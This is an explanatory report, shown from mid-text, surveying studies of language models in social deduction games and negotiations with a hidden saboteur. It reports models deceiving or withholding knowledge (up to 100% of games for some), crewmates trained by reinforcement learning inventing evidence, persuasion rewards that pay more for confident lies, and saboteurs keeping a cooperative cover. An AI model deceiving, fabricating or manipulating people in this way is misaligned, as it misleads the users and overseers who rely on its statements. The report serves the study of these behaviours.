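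Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent, and Grok 4.6 most often withheld what it knew. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent.

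The informed agents gained little from deception. They had a food room to themselves in 91% of games, and this figure varied little whether they behaved honestly or deceptively. The game therefore shows that models may deceive without being specifically rewarded for it, but it does not show that they deceive because it helps them win.

Honest agents had trouble getting others to believe them. The listeners had no reason to think that anyone knew where the death room was. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those who openly doubted it entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. This fits the idea that scepticism can make agents discard useful information, though it doesn't prove that doubt caused the difference.

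When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The share of honest games in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. But the number of games in which the informed agent made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of those 42 games, it denied knowing which room was the death room.

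## Among Us: language models that learn to discuss suspects

In *Four Bridges*, honest agents often failed to convince others because listeners had no reason to think that anyone knew the answer. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues at Stanford University trained language models to make useful statements and to judge those of others. The models learned by playing a simplified version of *Among Us*, without examples of human discussion.

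### Statements that other players can check

The standard game is played in text, with four crewmates and one impostor in a two-by-two grid of rooms. At each step, a player reads which room it is in, who else is there and who is leaving, and then picks an action from a list. Each crewmate has four tasks to complete and sees nothing while working on one, so it can miss a killing in the same room. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room but must then wait before killing again. It can also pretend to work by standing still, which looks the same as working to the other players.

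When a player reports a body, the survivors meet. Each speaks twice, in random order, using at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then everyone votes. The player with the most votes is out, unless there is a tie or most players abstain. Crewmates win by finishing every task or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

In Mafia, the killers choose their victim in secret, so a villager's accusation is usually not based on anything another villager could have seen. In *Among Us*, other players can sometimes check an accusation against what they saw. Suppose Yellow says that Green was leaving the room where the body lay. Anyone who was in the room can confirm this if it is true, and anyone who was with Green elsewhere at that moment knows it is false. But if only Yellow and Green were nearby, the others have to choose between their accounts, and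 a lie may go undetected.

### Three training signals

The researchers used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model. It can read a long game with relatively little computation because the computation for each new token does not grow with the length of the text. Each possible vote is a single token, so before the discussion and after every message, a program can ask a crewmate whom it would vote for and record the probability it gives each player. The answers serve as the crewmate's beliefs and do not affect the game.

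The first training signal is a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with additional rewards for completing tasks. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original use of language. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the models soon output random tokens. The result of a game is weak evidence of whether a particular message helped, since a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose.

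The listening signal trains each crewmate to identify the impostor. It uses the same loss as Hidden Agenda, −ln p, where p is the probability the crewmate assigns to the true impostor. Here, training applies the loss before the discussion and after each message, so the model can learn what both its own observations and other players' messages imply.

The speaking signal rewards a crewmate for the effect of its message:

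speaking reward = B(after) − B(before)

B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates each assign to the true impostor. Suppose Green is the impostor, and Yellow tells the others that Green was leaving the room where the body was. Green replies by accusing Blue. The table shows how much each crewmate might suspect Green.

| Crewmate | Before | After Yellow's message | After Green's reply |
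|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pink | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Total (B) | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.55 |

Yellow's reward is 1.70 − 1.20 = 0.50. Pink's listening loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92 after Yellow's message, then rises to 1.39 after Green's. When the researchers trained impostors, they reversed the speaking signal, so Green would get 0.15 for its reply.

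Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* and explain why it depends on the change in belief. A reward based on the level of belief would give a speaker credit for listeners who already agreed. Before discounting, the changes over a discussion add up to the final belief minus the initial one, so a speaker cannot increase the reward simply by prolonging the discussion.

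### Shortcuts that the researchers had to block

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found ways to win without discussion. In some runs they all stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke. In others they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Like the password described at the start of this report, these conventions fail as soon as the impostor knows about them.

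The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate fixed. That crewmate had learned only from the listening signal and could not adopt a new convention, so the others had to play in a way that made sense to an outsider.

### What each signal added

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the impostor 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Training on the listening signal alone raised this to 62%. Model size mattered much less. A 169-million-parameter model reached 60% after the same training, while a 7-billion-parameter model without it reached only 22%.

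The researchers then compared how often crewmates won against an impostor that had learned only from the listening signal. They trained each version three times and reported the range from worst to best.

| Training | Result in the standard game |
|---|---|
| None, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | Crewmates won less than 20% of games |
| Winning | Well above both untrained models |
| Listening | Good at identifying the impostor, but poor at choosing actions and discussing evidence |
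| Winning and listening | Much better than winning alone |
| Winning, listening and speaking | Twice the win rate of winning alone |

When the researchers took a model that could already identify impostors and trained it only to win, it soon lost that ability and went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

The case for the speaking signal is weaker. Sarkar and colleagues describe its additional benefit as relatively small, and note that models without it already shared their suspicions. They also gave the listening signal a weight of 3.0 in the full version but 0.1 in the version without the speaking signal, because other weights made training unstable. Some or all of the difference between the two versions could therefore come from the change in the listening signal's weight.

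### Different layouts and group sizes

The researchers trained on three layouts with three to five tasks per crewmate, always with five players. They then tested the crewmates on two new layouts, with two to six tasks and with four to six players. The ranking of the training methods stayed mostly the same. The layout made little difference, though crewmates did slightly better in small ones, where someone is more likely to witness a killing. More tasks lowered their win rate because it became harder to win without finding the impostor.

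More players raised the win rate considerably, and the rules help explain why. With five players, one killing and one mistaken vote leave two crewmates and the impostor. The next killing ends the game before a second vote, so the crewmates can then win only by finishing their tasks. With six players, the same sequence leaves enough crewmates for another vote.

### Impostors trained against the crewmates

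The researchers also alternated between training impostors against the current crewmates and training crewmates against the new impostors. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run. Even crewmates that had trained only against the original impostor still performed fairly well against a new impostor trained to beat them.

This is a harder test than Hidden Agenda, where each group faced one impostor throughout training. But it covers only what a small model could discover with one training method, and the impostor won nearly half the games.

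The trained impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and accuse someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support claims others had already made, so they sometimes helped the impostor. In one sample game, the impostor persuaded one of the last two crewmates to vote out the other.

### What the crewmates learned to say

The untrained model often digressed into made-up stories about the game. The trained crewmates usually named or directly accused the impostor, and some mentioned what they had seen, such as a player walking away from the room where the body was.

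Naming a player generally made others more likely to vote to eject that player. A sample on the study's project page suggests that this can happen even when the speaker defends the player. One crewmate said that Player 4 was not the impostor, then voted to eject Player 4. But an earlier message had accused Player 4, which might explain the vote.

If most of a message's effect comes from the name it contains, the models may be using language mainly to point at suspects, much as players in Hidden Agenda did with their non-binding votes. Replacing each message with the name alone would show how much the rest of the message mattered.

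The crewmates also made up evidence. In one game, Yellow had found Purple's body, but Green, a crewmate, announced that Red had killed Blue. Blue, who was still alive, responded by accusing Red as well. Red was the impostor, and the crewmates won.

### When the speaking signal rewards a false claim

The speaking signal partly favours the truth, because the program compares listeners' beliefs with the impostor's real identity. A crewmate that persuades others to suspect an innocent player usually loses reward, and one that accuses at random gains nothing on average. But the signal does not depend on whether the message is true. If an invented sighting of the real impostor convinces more listeners than an honest report would, the crewmate gets more reward for inventing it.

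The signal can also encourage a crewmate to sound more certain than it is. Suppose Pink thinks Green and Blue are equally likely to be the impostor, while Yellow has evidence that makes it 60% likely to be Green. Yellow can report this evidence honestly or falsely claim to have seen Green kill someone. The table shows the average effect on Pink if Pink believes Yellow.

| Yellow's message | Pink's new belief in Green | Yellow's average reward | Average change in Pink's listening loss |
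|---|---|---|---|
| Green is slightly more likely | 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| I saw Green do it | 0.9 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

The lie earns four times as much reward, even though it makes Pink's beliefs worse by the standard of the listening loss. The speaking reward adds as much for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 as it subtracts for a fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so speakers gain by pushing listeners as far as possible towards the likelier suspect. The listening loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Rewarding speakers for reducing their listeners' loss would remove the advantage of exaggerating in this example.

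Listeners that keep learning offer some protection. If Pink learns that such claims are right only 60% of the time, the lie will move its belief only to 0.6 and earn no more than the honest message. But a crewmate that actually saw the killing would then have trouble convincing Pink. The fixed crewmate cannot learn to discount false claims, so training always included a listener that might still believe them.

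Sarkar and colleagues consider the invented evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness in future work. They could not tell whether the inventions came from the limited memory of small models or would persist in larger models.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, provide evidence that it can persist. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward was the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small amount for correct formatting. With a sceptical juror, made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of these claims were probably errors rather than deliberate lies.

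The result shows that greater size alone does not prevent fabrication. It doesn't establish how much fabrication to expect from larger crewmates, because the prosecutors earned their reward by arguing for a fixed side, whereas the crewmates had to move others towards the truth. Wei and colleagues best balanced persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable arguments with penalties for unacceptable ones.

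### Stronger models in the same game

Later studies of *Among Us* have mostly tested stronger models without training them to play. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games with 18 models. As impostors, reasoning models won much more often than other models, but they had no such advantage as crewmates. In a separate set of games with two open models, crewmates almost never lied. This suggests that crewmates in the Stanford study invented evidence because of their training or the model's small size, rather than because of their role.

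A model can win often as impostor without being good at lying. Mirakhor tested 21 models in 8,718 games and measured how much the crewmates suspected the impostor before and after each discussion. This measure is close to the reversed speaking signal, but it wasn't used as a reward. For every model, suspicion of the impostor rose on average during discussion. Impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, and ratings based on their wins correlated at only 0.22 with their success at reducing suspicion.

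Mirakhor's crewmates won 93.5% of games with four crewmates and one impostor, compared with 51% to 56% in the Stanford study. But the game gave them a lot of help. It kept a structured record of what each player had seen, alerted listeners when a claim contradicted the facts, and rejected many statements that the speaker had no basis for. Without the structured record, about 60% of statements in meetings contained hallucinations. So even when claims can be checked, capable models may need outside help to take advantage of that.

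In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that impostors won more often than crewmates in 1,100 games between copies of the Llama 3.2 model. Whether crewmates won was related to the number of players they ejected, but had little or no relationship to the amount of discussion. Impostors mostly gave vague answers instead of telling outright lies, which gives other players less to check.

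Win rates can also overstate how much discussion contributed. In one set of 192 games run by Ahn and colleagues, crewmates won 105, but 98 of those wins came from finishing tasks and only 7 from voting out the impostors. The win rates in the Stanford study also combine both kinds of victory, so they only indirectly measure how well the crewmates learned to discuss suspects. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* measures and rewards the two skills separately, in other hidden-role games.

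## Rewarding language models for reading and steering others

A player in a hidden-role game has to work out who its opponents are and then get others to act on that judgement. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues call these skills social reading and social influence. They trained small models, with about 4 to 14 billion parameters, on each skill separately and then on both together, mostly in Avalon and Werewolf (a version of Mafia).

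### Why winning and losing taught little

The researchers first rewarded models only for winning. In each of six games, one player was a model that learned, and its role changed from game to game. The other players were language models that did not learn. The learning model received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, so its average reward was its win rate.

The model did best in Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments that enact policies for one team or the other. Its reward averaged 0.61 over training and ended at 0.63, figures so close that any improvement was probably small or came early. In Avalon, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25, so it stayed near its starting level for most of training. In Werewolf, the reward once reached 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. The other three games brought little lasting improvement.

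The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), helps explain this. Like the group-relative baseline described earlier, it compares each game's reward with the average for a group of similar games, but it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the model wins one game out of four, the winning game gets an advantage of +1.73 and each losing game gets −0.58. The update makes everything the model said in the winning game more likely, including any false accusations, and everything it said in the losing games less likely, including any correct accusations. If the model loses all four, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing.

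These errors average out over many games, but slowly. If one way of raising a suspicion wins 55% of games and another wins 50%, the program would need about 800 games with each for the difference in win rates to reach two standard errors.

Rewarding a language model for winning can work if training includes other safeguards. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B play every seat in Werewolf and rewarded the winning side. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. But it had first learned from games between human experts, and GPT-5 checked its statements during training so that poor ones earned no credit for a win. Without such precautions, training easily failed. One team always wins, however badly both play, so the model could be rewarded even when it repeated the instructions or mixed languages.

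### Rewarding correct suspicions

For social reading, Zhang and colleagues gave the model part of a game's transcript and asked it to name each player's team in *Avalon* or the werewolves in *Werewolf*. The program had the true roles and could score every answer immediately, which provided a signal much like the listening signal in *Among Us*. The table shows accuracy early and late in training.

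| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | No final result | 0.29 → 0.38 |

The Avalon figures look better than they are because most players are loyal. In a five-player game, a model that called everyone loyal would score 0.60 without finding any Spies. Early versions of DeepSeek-7B's reward traded success at spotting evil players against accuracy on good ones. The paper includes a DeepSeek-7B curve for Avalon but describes it as a placeholder until a stable run finishes.

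Qwen2.5-7B improved most in the later stages of a game. The Werewolf figures here are F1 scores, which combine the share of accused players who were werewolves with the share of werewolves the model accused.

| Stage of the game | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
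| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Early in training, the model did worse as a game went on, even though it had more evidence. By the end of training, it did better after the first mission or day than during it, which suggests that it had learned to use votes and results instead of being confused by a longer transcript. Four separate Werewolf runs all improved, by 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points.

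Direct training of this kind can make a small model perform as well as much larger ones on a narrow task. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 five-player games based on Avalon, without special roles. Each model took the viewpoint of one loyal player and had to name both evil players among the other four. A random guess would be right one time in six.

| Model | Games with both evil players named, out of 25 |
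|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

With only 25 games, differences of two or three could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B had also trained on 225 games from the same source, in which language models wrote all the dialogue. When Saad and colleagues tested it on 20 games between humans, it named both evil players in 7, compared with 4 before training and 8 for an untrained copy with a different prompt.

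Training on the F1 score can also teach a model to accuse too many players. Accusing all four other players earns 0.67 without any evidence, while accusing two at random earns 0.5 on average. With Saad and colleagues' first set of rewards, reinforcement learning raised the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.85, but the number of games in which the model named exactly the two evil players fell from 13 to 12. That number rose to 18 only after they revised the rewards, partly to check that the model suspected the evil players more than the good ones.

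### Why the Assassin learned from winning alone

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to play a single Avalon role, again rewarding only wins. Models trained as the Assassin improved steadily, but those trained as Merlin, an ordinary loyal player or an ordinary Spy did not.

If the loyal side completes three missions, the Assassin wins only by correctly guessing who Merlin is. Rewarding wins is then almost the same as rewarding a correct reading of one player. If this happens in half of all games, an Assassin that improves its guesses from one in three correct to two in three raises its overall win rate from 67% to 83%. Detecting that difference would take about 50 games at each skill level, compared with 800 in the earlier example. A loyal player's result also depends on other players' votes, the missions and the Assassin's guess, so one good judgement has much less effect on it.

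The Assassin's messages became much shorter during training. It mostly agreed briefly during missions and votes and saved its effort for the final guess. An agent that quietly goes along with the group gives the others little to judge it by, but the researchers measured only the Assassin's reward and message length, not how much suspicion it attracted.

### Steering votes and approvals

The first test of social influence used One Night Werewolf, which has one discussion followed by one vote. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wins if the werewolf's team does. During the discussion, the Minion chose an innocent player as its target. It earned more reward when the other players voted for that target and not for the werewolf.

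The second test used votes on mission teams in Avalon. The other players voted once on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model and voted again. The model earned a reward if the final result matched its assigned goal of approval or rejection, and additional reward for votes that shifted toward that goal.

The table shows the increases from the first 20 training steps to the last 20, in percentage points.

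| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Wins for the werewolf's team | Avalon votes with the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

The Avalon task gave more consistent gains. Comparing votes before and after a message makes it easier to isolate the message's effect, and the model only had to argue about a team that had already been proposed. The Minion had to choose a target and invent a plausible case against them. Across four Minion runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in votes for the target ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points, so the differences between models may partly be due to chance.

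Training the Minion made the misaligned side stronger. The Minion's reward depended on how others voted, not on whether its messages were true. The Avalon reward could likewise train a loyal player to block a team with a Spy on it or train a Spy to get that team approved. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same skill could be used to manipulate as well as to coordinate. They also could not tell whether the messages worked through evidence, confidence, repetition or some weakness in the particular models that received them.

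### How persuasion spreads mistakes

A loyal player can do harm by persuading others if its own suspicions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Werewolf by changing the good side's instructions, without further training. In the reading prompt, they asked players to keep track of who might hold which role. In the influence prompt, they asked players to plan what effect they wanted to have on others. The table shows the good side's win rate.

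| Model | Neither prompt | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B did worst when it planned its influence without tracking roles, and best when it did both. Its fall from 21% to 12% with the influence prompt alone is the only direct sign of harm, since that prompt slightly or moderately helped the other four models. If each figure came from 100 games, the fall would be only 1.7 standard errors, while the rise from 12% to 34% when it also tracked roles would be nearly four. So for this model, the evidence that planning influence works better with role tracking is stronger than the evidence that planning influence alone does harm.

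A simple calculation shows why it could do harm. Suppose the villagers would vote out a werewolf with probability g if left to themselves. One speaker's suspicion is right with probability a, and the group follows that speaker with probability s. The chance of voting out a werewolf is then

(1 − s)g + sa = g + s(a − g)

More persuasion therefore helps only if the speaker's judgement is better than the group's. The table uses g = 0.4.

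| Chance that the speaker is right | Group follows 20% of the time | Group follows 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Listeners could protect themselves by discounting weak accusations, but many language models don't do this well. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 40 open models 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player accused or voiced suspicion of another. The models rated how much each message changed their view of the players involved, from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards werewolf).

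When a model already trusted the accuser, its view of the accused moved by 0.94 on average if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Accusing someone also tended to make the accuser look more innocent, which gives a trusted werewolf a second reason to accuse others. Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted werewolves they already distrusted, but trusted werewolves still misled them just as easily. The researchers reminded each model of its earlier opinion before asking how it had changed, which may have affected the size of the shift.

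A sound belief is also of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tested three models that process images and text. It reports that even when the models stated their beliefs before acting, they committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief still allowed several answers. A reward based on beliefs beat a reward for the final result in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

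### Training a whole side together

Zhang and colleagues next combined the two skills in complete games. One model played every member of a team, with each copy seeing only what its role allowed. The reward for a game was

R = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × useful events − λ₄ × format errors − λ₅ × leaks

- Reading measures how accurate the players' stated suspicions were.
- Influence measures whether other players' later decisions moved in the intended direction.
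- Useful events include voting out an opponent and protecting a teammate.
- Leaks are public statements that illegally reveal private information.
- The λ values set the weight of each part.

The team's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. Accuracy at identifying players' roles also rose, to about 0.70 in six-player Werewolf and between 0.85 and 0.90 in Avalon.

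These gains are much larger than those from rewarding wins, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because the earlier one trained a single player and this one trained the whole team. Zhang and colleagues say that preliminary attempts to train a team on wins alone were unstable. The new reward did not include winning, but some of the useful events were close to it, since villagers win Werewolf by voting out werewolves. The rising win rate is therefore not a fully independent check on the method.

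The trained nine-player team also did well against werewolves played by nine other models, in 100 games against each. It won 72% of games against Kimi-K2.5, 94% against Qwen3.7-Max and 96% against Qwen3-4B. No untrained team played the same opponents for comparison, and none of the opponents could learn from its defeats. A werewolf trained to beat this team would be a harder test.

The trained model also never had unfamiliar teammates in these games, because it played every villager. Most of the players who followed its suggestions were therefore copies of itself. The team might have developed habits that strangers would not understand, like the *Among Us* crewmates who agreed to vote out anyone who spoke. A trained villager among strangers would have to work out whom to trust and also earn their trust, which is closer to the problem most agents would face outside the game.

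### Ratings of complete games

Zhang and colleagues also asked evaluators to rate complete nine-player games from 1 to 5, without telling them whether the trained or original model had played the villagers. The evaluators saw everyone's roles and the villagers' private reasoning. The table gives the averages from 89 ratings of each version.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
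| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

The trained model clearly improved in every category except human-like play, where the difference could be due to chance. Its scores were all still below the midpoint of the scale. Its players could still repeat accusations or change their suspicions abruptly, even when their underlying beliefs and votes had become more useful.

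The paper describes the evaluators as human, but parts of it suggest that a language model supplied many of the ratings. It refers to an "evaluator model family" and repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because of an overlap with the evaluator. The main comparison covers 74 pairs of games. If a model rated both games in each pair, it supplied 148 of the 178 ratings and people supplied the other 30. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how human players would judge the trained model, and no humans played with or against it.

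### How leading models play

Early work on language models in Avalon focused on whether they could play at all. AvalonBench (2023) tested them in single games against rule-based opponents, and Strategist (2024) used tree search to improve their decisions. By 2026, leading models were playing each other in large tournaments.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran about 31,500 eight-player games of Werewolf with leading models available that February. Because wins depend on a model's teammates and role, they estimated each model's contribution in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and helped their team both as villagers and as werewolves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the Seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' identities. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two models struggled to share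 what they knew without attracting suspicion, which is more a problem of influencing other players than of reading them. GPT-5 mini ranked last and weakened its team in every role.

A model's skill at finding saboteurs can also differ from its skill at being one. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) rated ten models separately for each side of The Resistance, which is Avalon without the special roles. GPT-5 mini was the best loyal player (1296) but only an average Spy (1076). The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B was also an average Spy (1050) but the worst loyal player (603). GPT-5 mini did much better here than in the Werewolf tournament, partly because its opponents were mostly small models. A high rating in one role against one set of opponents is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do in another role or against other opponents.

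Leading models can also become more patient deceivers without further training. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon and, in some games, varied how much they reasoned before each decision. In five-player games with little reasoning, the evil players let early missions succeed only 36% of the time and sabotaged them in the rest. With more reasoning, they let them succeed in 9 of 12 games, though this is a small sample. This strategy builds trust that the evil players can exploit later, and it makes an early success worthless as evidence of loyalty.

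## Negotiating with a covert saboteur

Loyal players in a hidden-role game all want the same result, so obstruction is a sign of disloyalty. But negotiators who all want a deal may still refuse one another's offers in the hope of better terms, which gives a saboteur an excuse for refusing. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether language models could identify a saboteur over a series of negotiations, and whether identifying it helped them reach deals.

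### Five parties and four votes

In one game, a delivery company called SkyDrop wants a permit for small freight depots in Chicago. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options, and a deal can be worth up to 100 points to that party. If the talks fail, each honest party gets a fixed payoff, between 60 and 70 points in the main setting.

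The parties take turns proposing a complete deal. The others then vote without seeing one another's votes, and each gives a short public explanation. The proposer counts as accepting, and the first deal that four of the five parties accept ends the game. If no deal has passed after 15 rounds, the talks fail.

The aviation board is the saboteur. The researchers set its payoff for failed talks above 100, so no deal can satisfy it, and told it to keep its public explanations consistent with its cover. They also told it that its vote matters only when decisive, and that voting with the majority at other times makes it look cooperative.

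Each honest party was either a hard bargainer or a general agent. The researchers told hard bargainers to refuse a merely acceptable deal until they were convinced that the others had no more to give. General agents were to accept any deal that beat their no-deal payoff and included one or two of their priorities. The main setting had two of each type. A second setting, with different private scores, had one hard bargainer and three general agents. Every game had at least seven deals that would leave all four honest parties better off than no deal.

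The same five parties played 20 different games in a row, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each condition. From one game to the next, each agent carried forward only a private trust score for every other party, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. The agents did not see transcripts of earlier games.

### Three ways to score trust

The first method adapts the beta reputation system from Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). After each game, the model reads the transcript and counts each party's positive and negative acts. Accepting an offer that meets the party's own stated conditions is positive. Raising a new objection without explanation after the others have resolved the old one is negative. A refusal alone counts as neither.

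If a party has P positive and N negative acts, a program calculates

p = P / (P + N) and n = N / (P + N)

a ← 0.9a + p

b ← 0.9b + n

trust = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Here a and b are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Both start at 0, so trust starts at 0.5. The factor 0.9 reduces the weight of old evidence over time.

Suppose the aviation board has three positive acts and one negative act in the first game. Then a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, and trust in the board rises to 1.75/3, or 0.58. In the second game, it has two negative acts and no positive ones, so p = 0 and n = 1. The update is

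a = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.675

b = 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225

trust = 1.675 / 3.9 = 0.43

Because the program turns the counts into shares, a game with one act has as much weight as a game with ten. A party with only positive acts would reach 0.84 after five games and could never exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

The second method is a rubric with five measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What lowers trust in a party |
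|---|---|
| Decisive refusals | Refusing deals that fail by one vote |
| Support for its proposals | Proposing deals that few others accept |
| Isolated refusals | Refusing when at most one other voter does |
| Narrow failures | Proposing deals that fail by one vote |
| Inconsistency | Voting against its own stated priorities |

The model chooses how much weight to give each measure and combines them into an obstruction score. It then updates its trust by the rule

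trust ← 0.7 × trust + 0.3 × (1 − obstruction)

If trust is 0.5 and the obstruction score is 0.8, for example, trust falls to 0.41. The model does this arithmetic itself.

The third method, free judgement, uses the same kind of update but lets the model choose the criteria for rating each party's behaviour. The two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, reported giving about three-quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction.

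When the saboteur refused everything, some hard bargainers took its consistency as a sign of reliability. In the main setting, when Grok agents used free judgement and had guidance on using their scores, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust of 0.56, compared with 0.31 among general agents. However, each party always had the same role, so other differences between the parties may explain part of the gap.

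### How well the agents identified the saboteur

An agent counted as identifying the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur less than every other party. Picking one of the four others at random would succeed 25% of the time. By the fifth game, agents in the main setting succeeded in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method.

The best method for identifying the saboteur differed between the two models. Averaged over the series, Gemini identified it about 98% of the time with free judgement and 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok identified it 96% to 97% of the time with the rubric and 75% to 89% with free judgement. The beta system was second best for both models, at 90% to 95%.

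The rubric does not reliably distinguish a hard bargainer from a saboteur. If their refusals together block a deal, both get the same score for decisive refusal and the same score for isolated refusal. When Gemini agents using the rubric voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer.

Agents can also rank the parties correctly and still give the saboteur a high trust score. Grok agents using free judgement without guidance gave it an average of 0.62, higher than the score they would give a stranger. Under the beta system, honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80 while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, partly because refusals alone didn't count against anyone. These scores could help an agent choose between parties, but an agent deciding about the saboteur alone would have had little warning.

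### The gap between trust and agreement

The researchers compared agents without trust scores with two other groups. One group saw its scores and a definition of trust but got no advice on using them. The other was also told that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a distrusted party to stop blocking could leave them worse off than settling. The guidance for proposing a deal was to consider giving up on a vote they could not win and make sure everyone else was satisfied.

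Trust scores alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model in either setting. In the setting with one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores. With free judgement, they reached a deal in 45.0% of games when they had only the scores and in 68.5% when they also had guidance.

Guidance could have helped agents form better trust scores or use their scores better. To separate these effects, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay test in which they gave agents with guidance the trust scores that agents without guidance had formed. The table shows the percentage of Grok's games that ended in a deal.

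| Setting and method | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Guidance throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard bargainer, beta system | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| One hard bargainer, rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| One hard bargainer, free judgement | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
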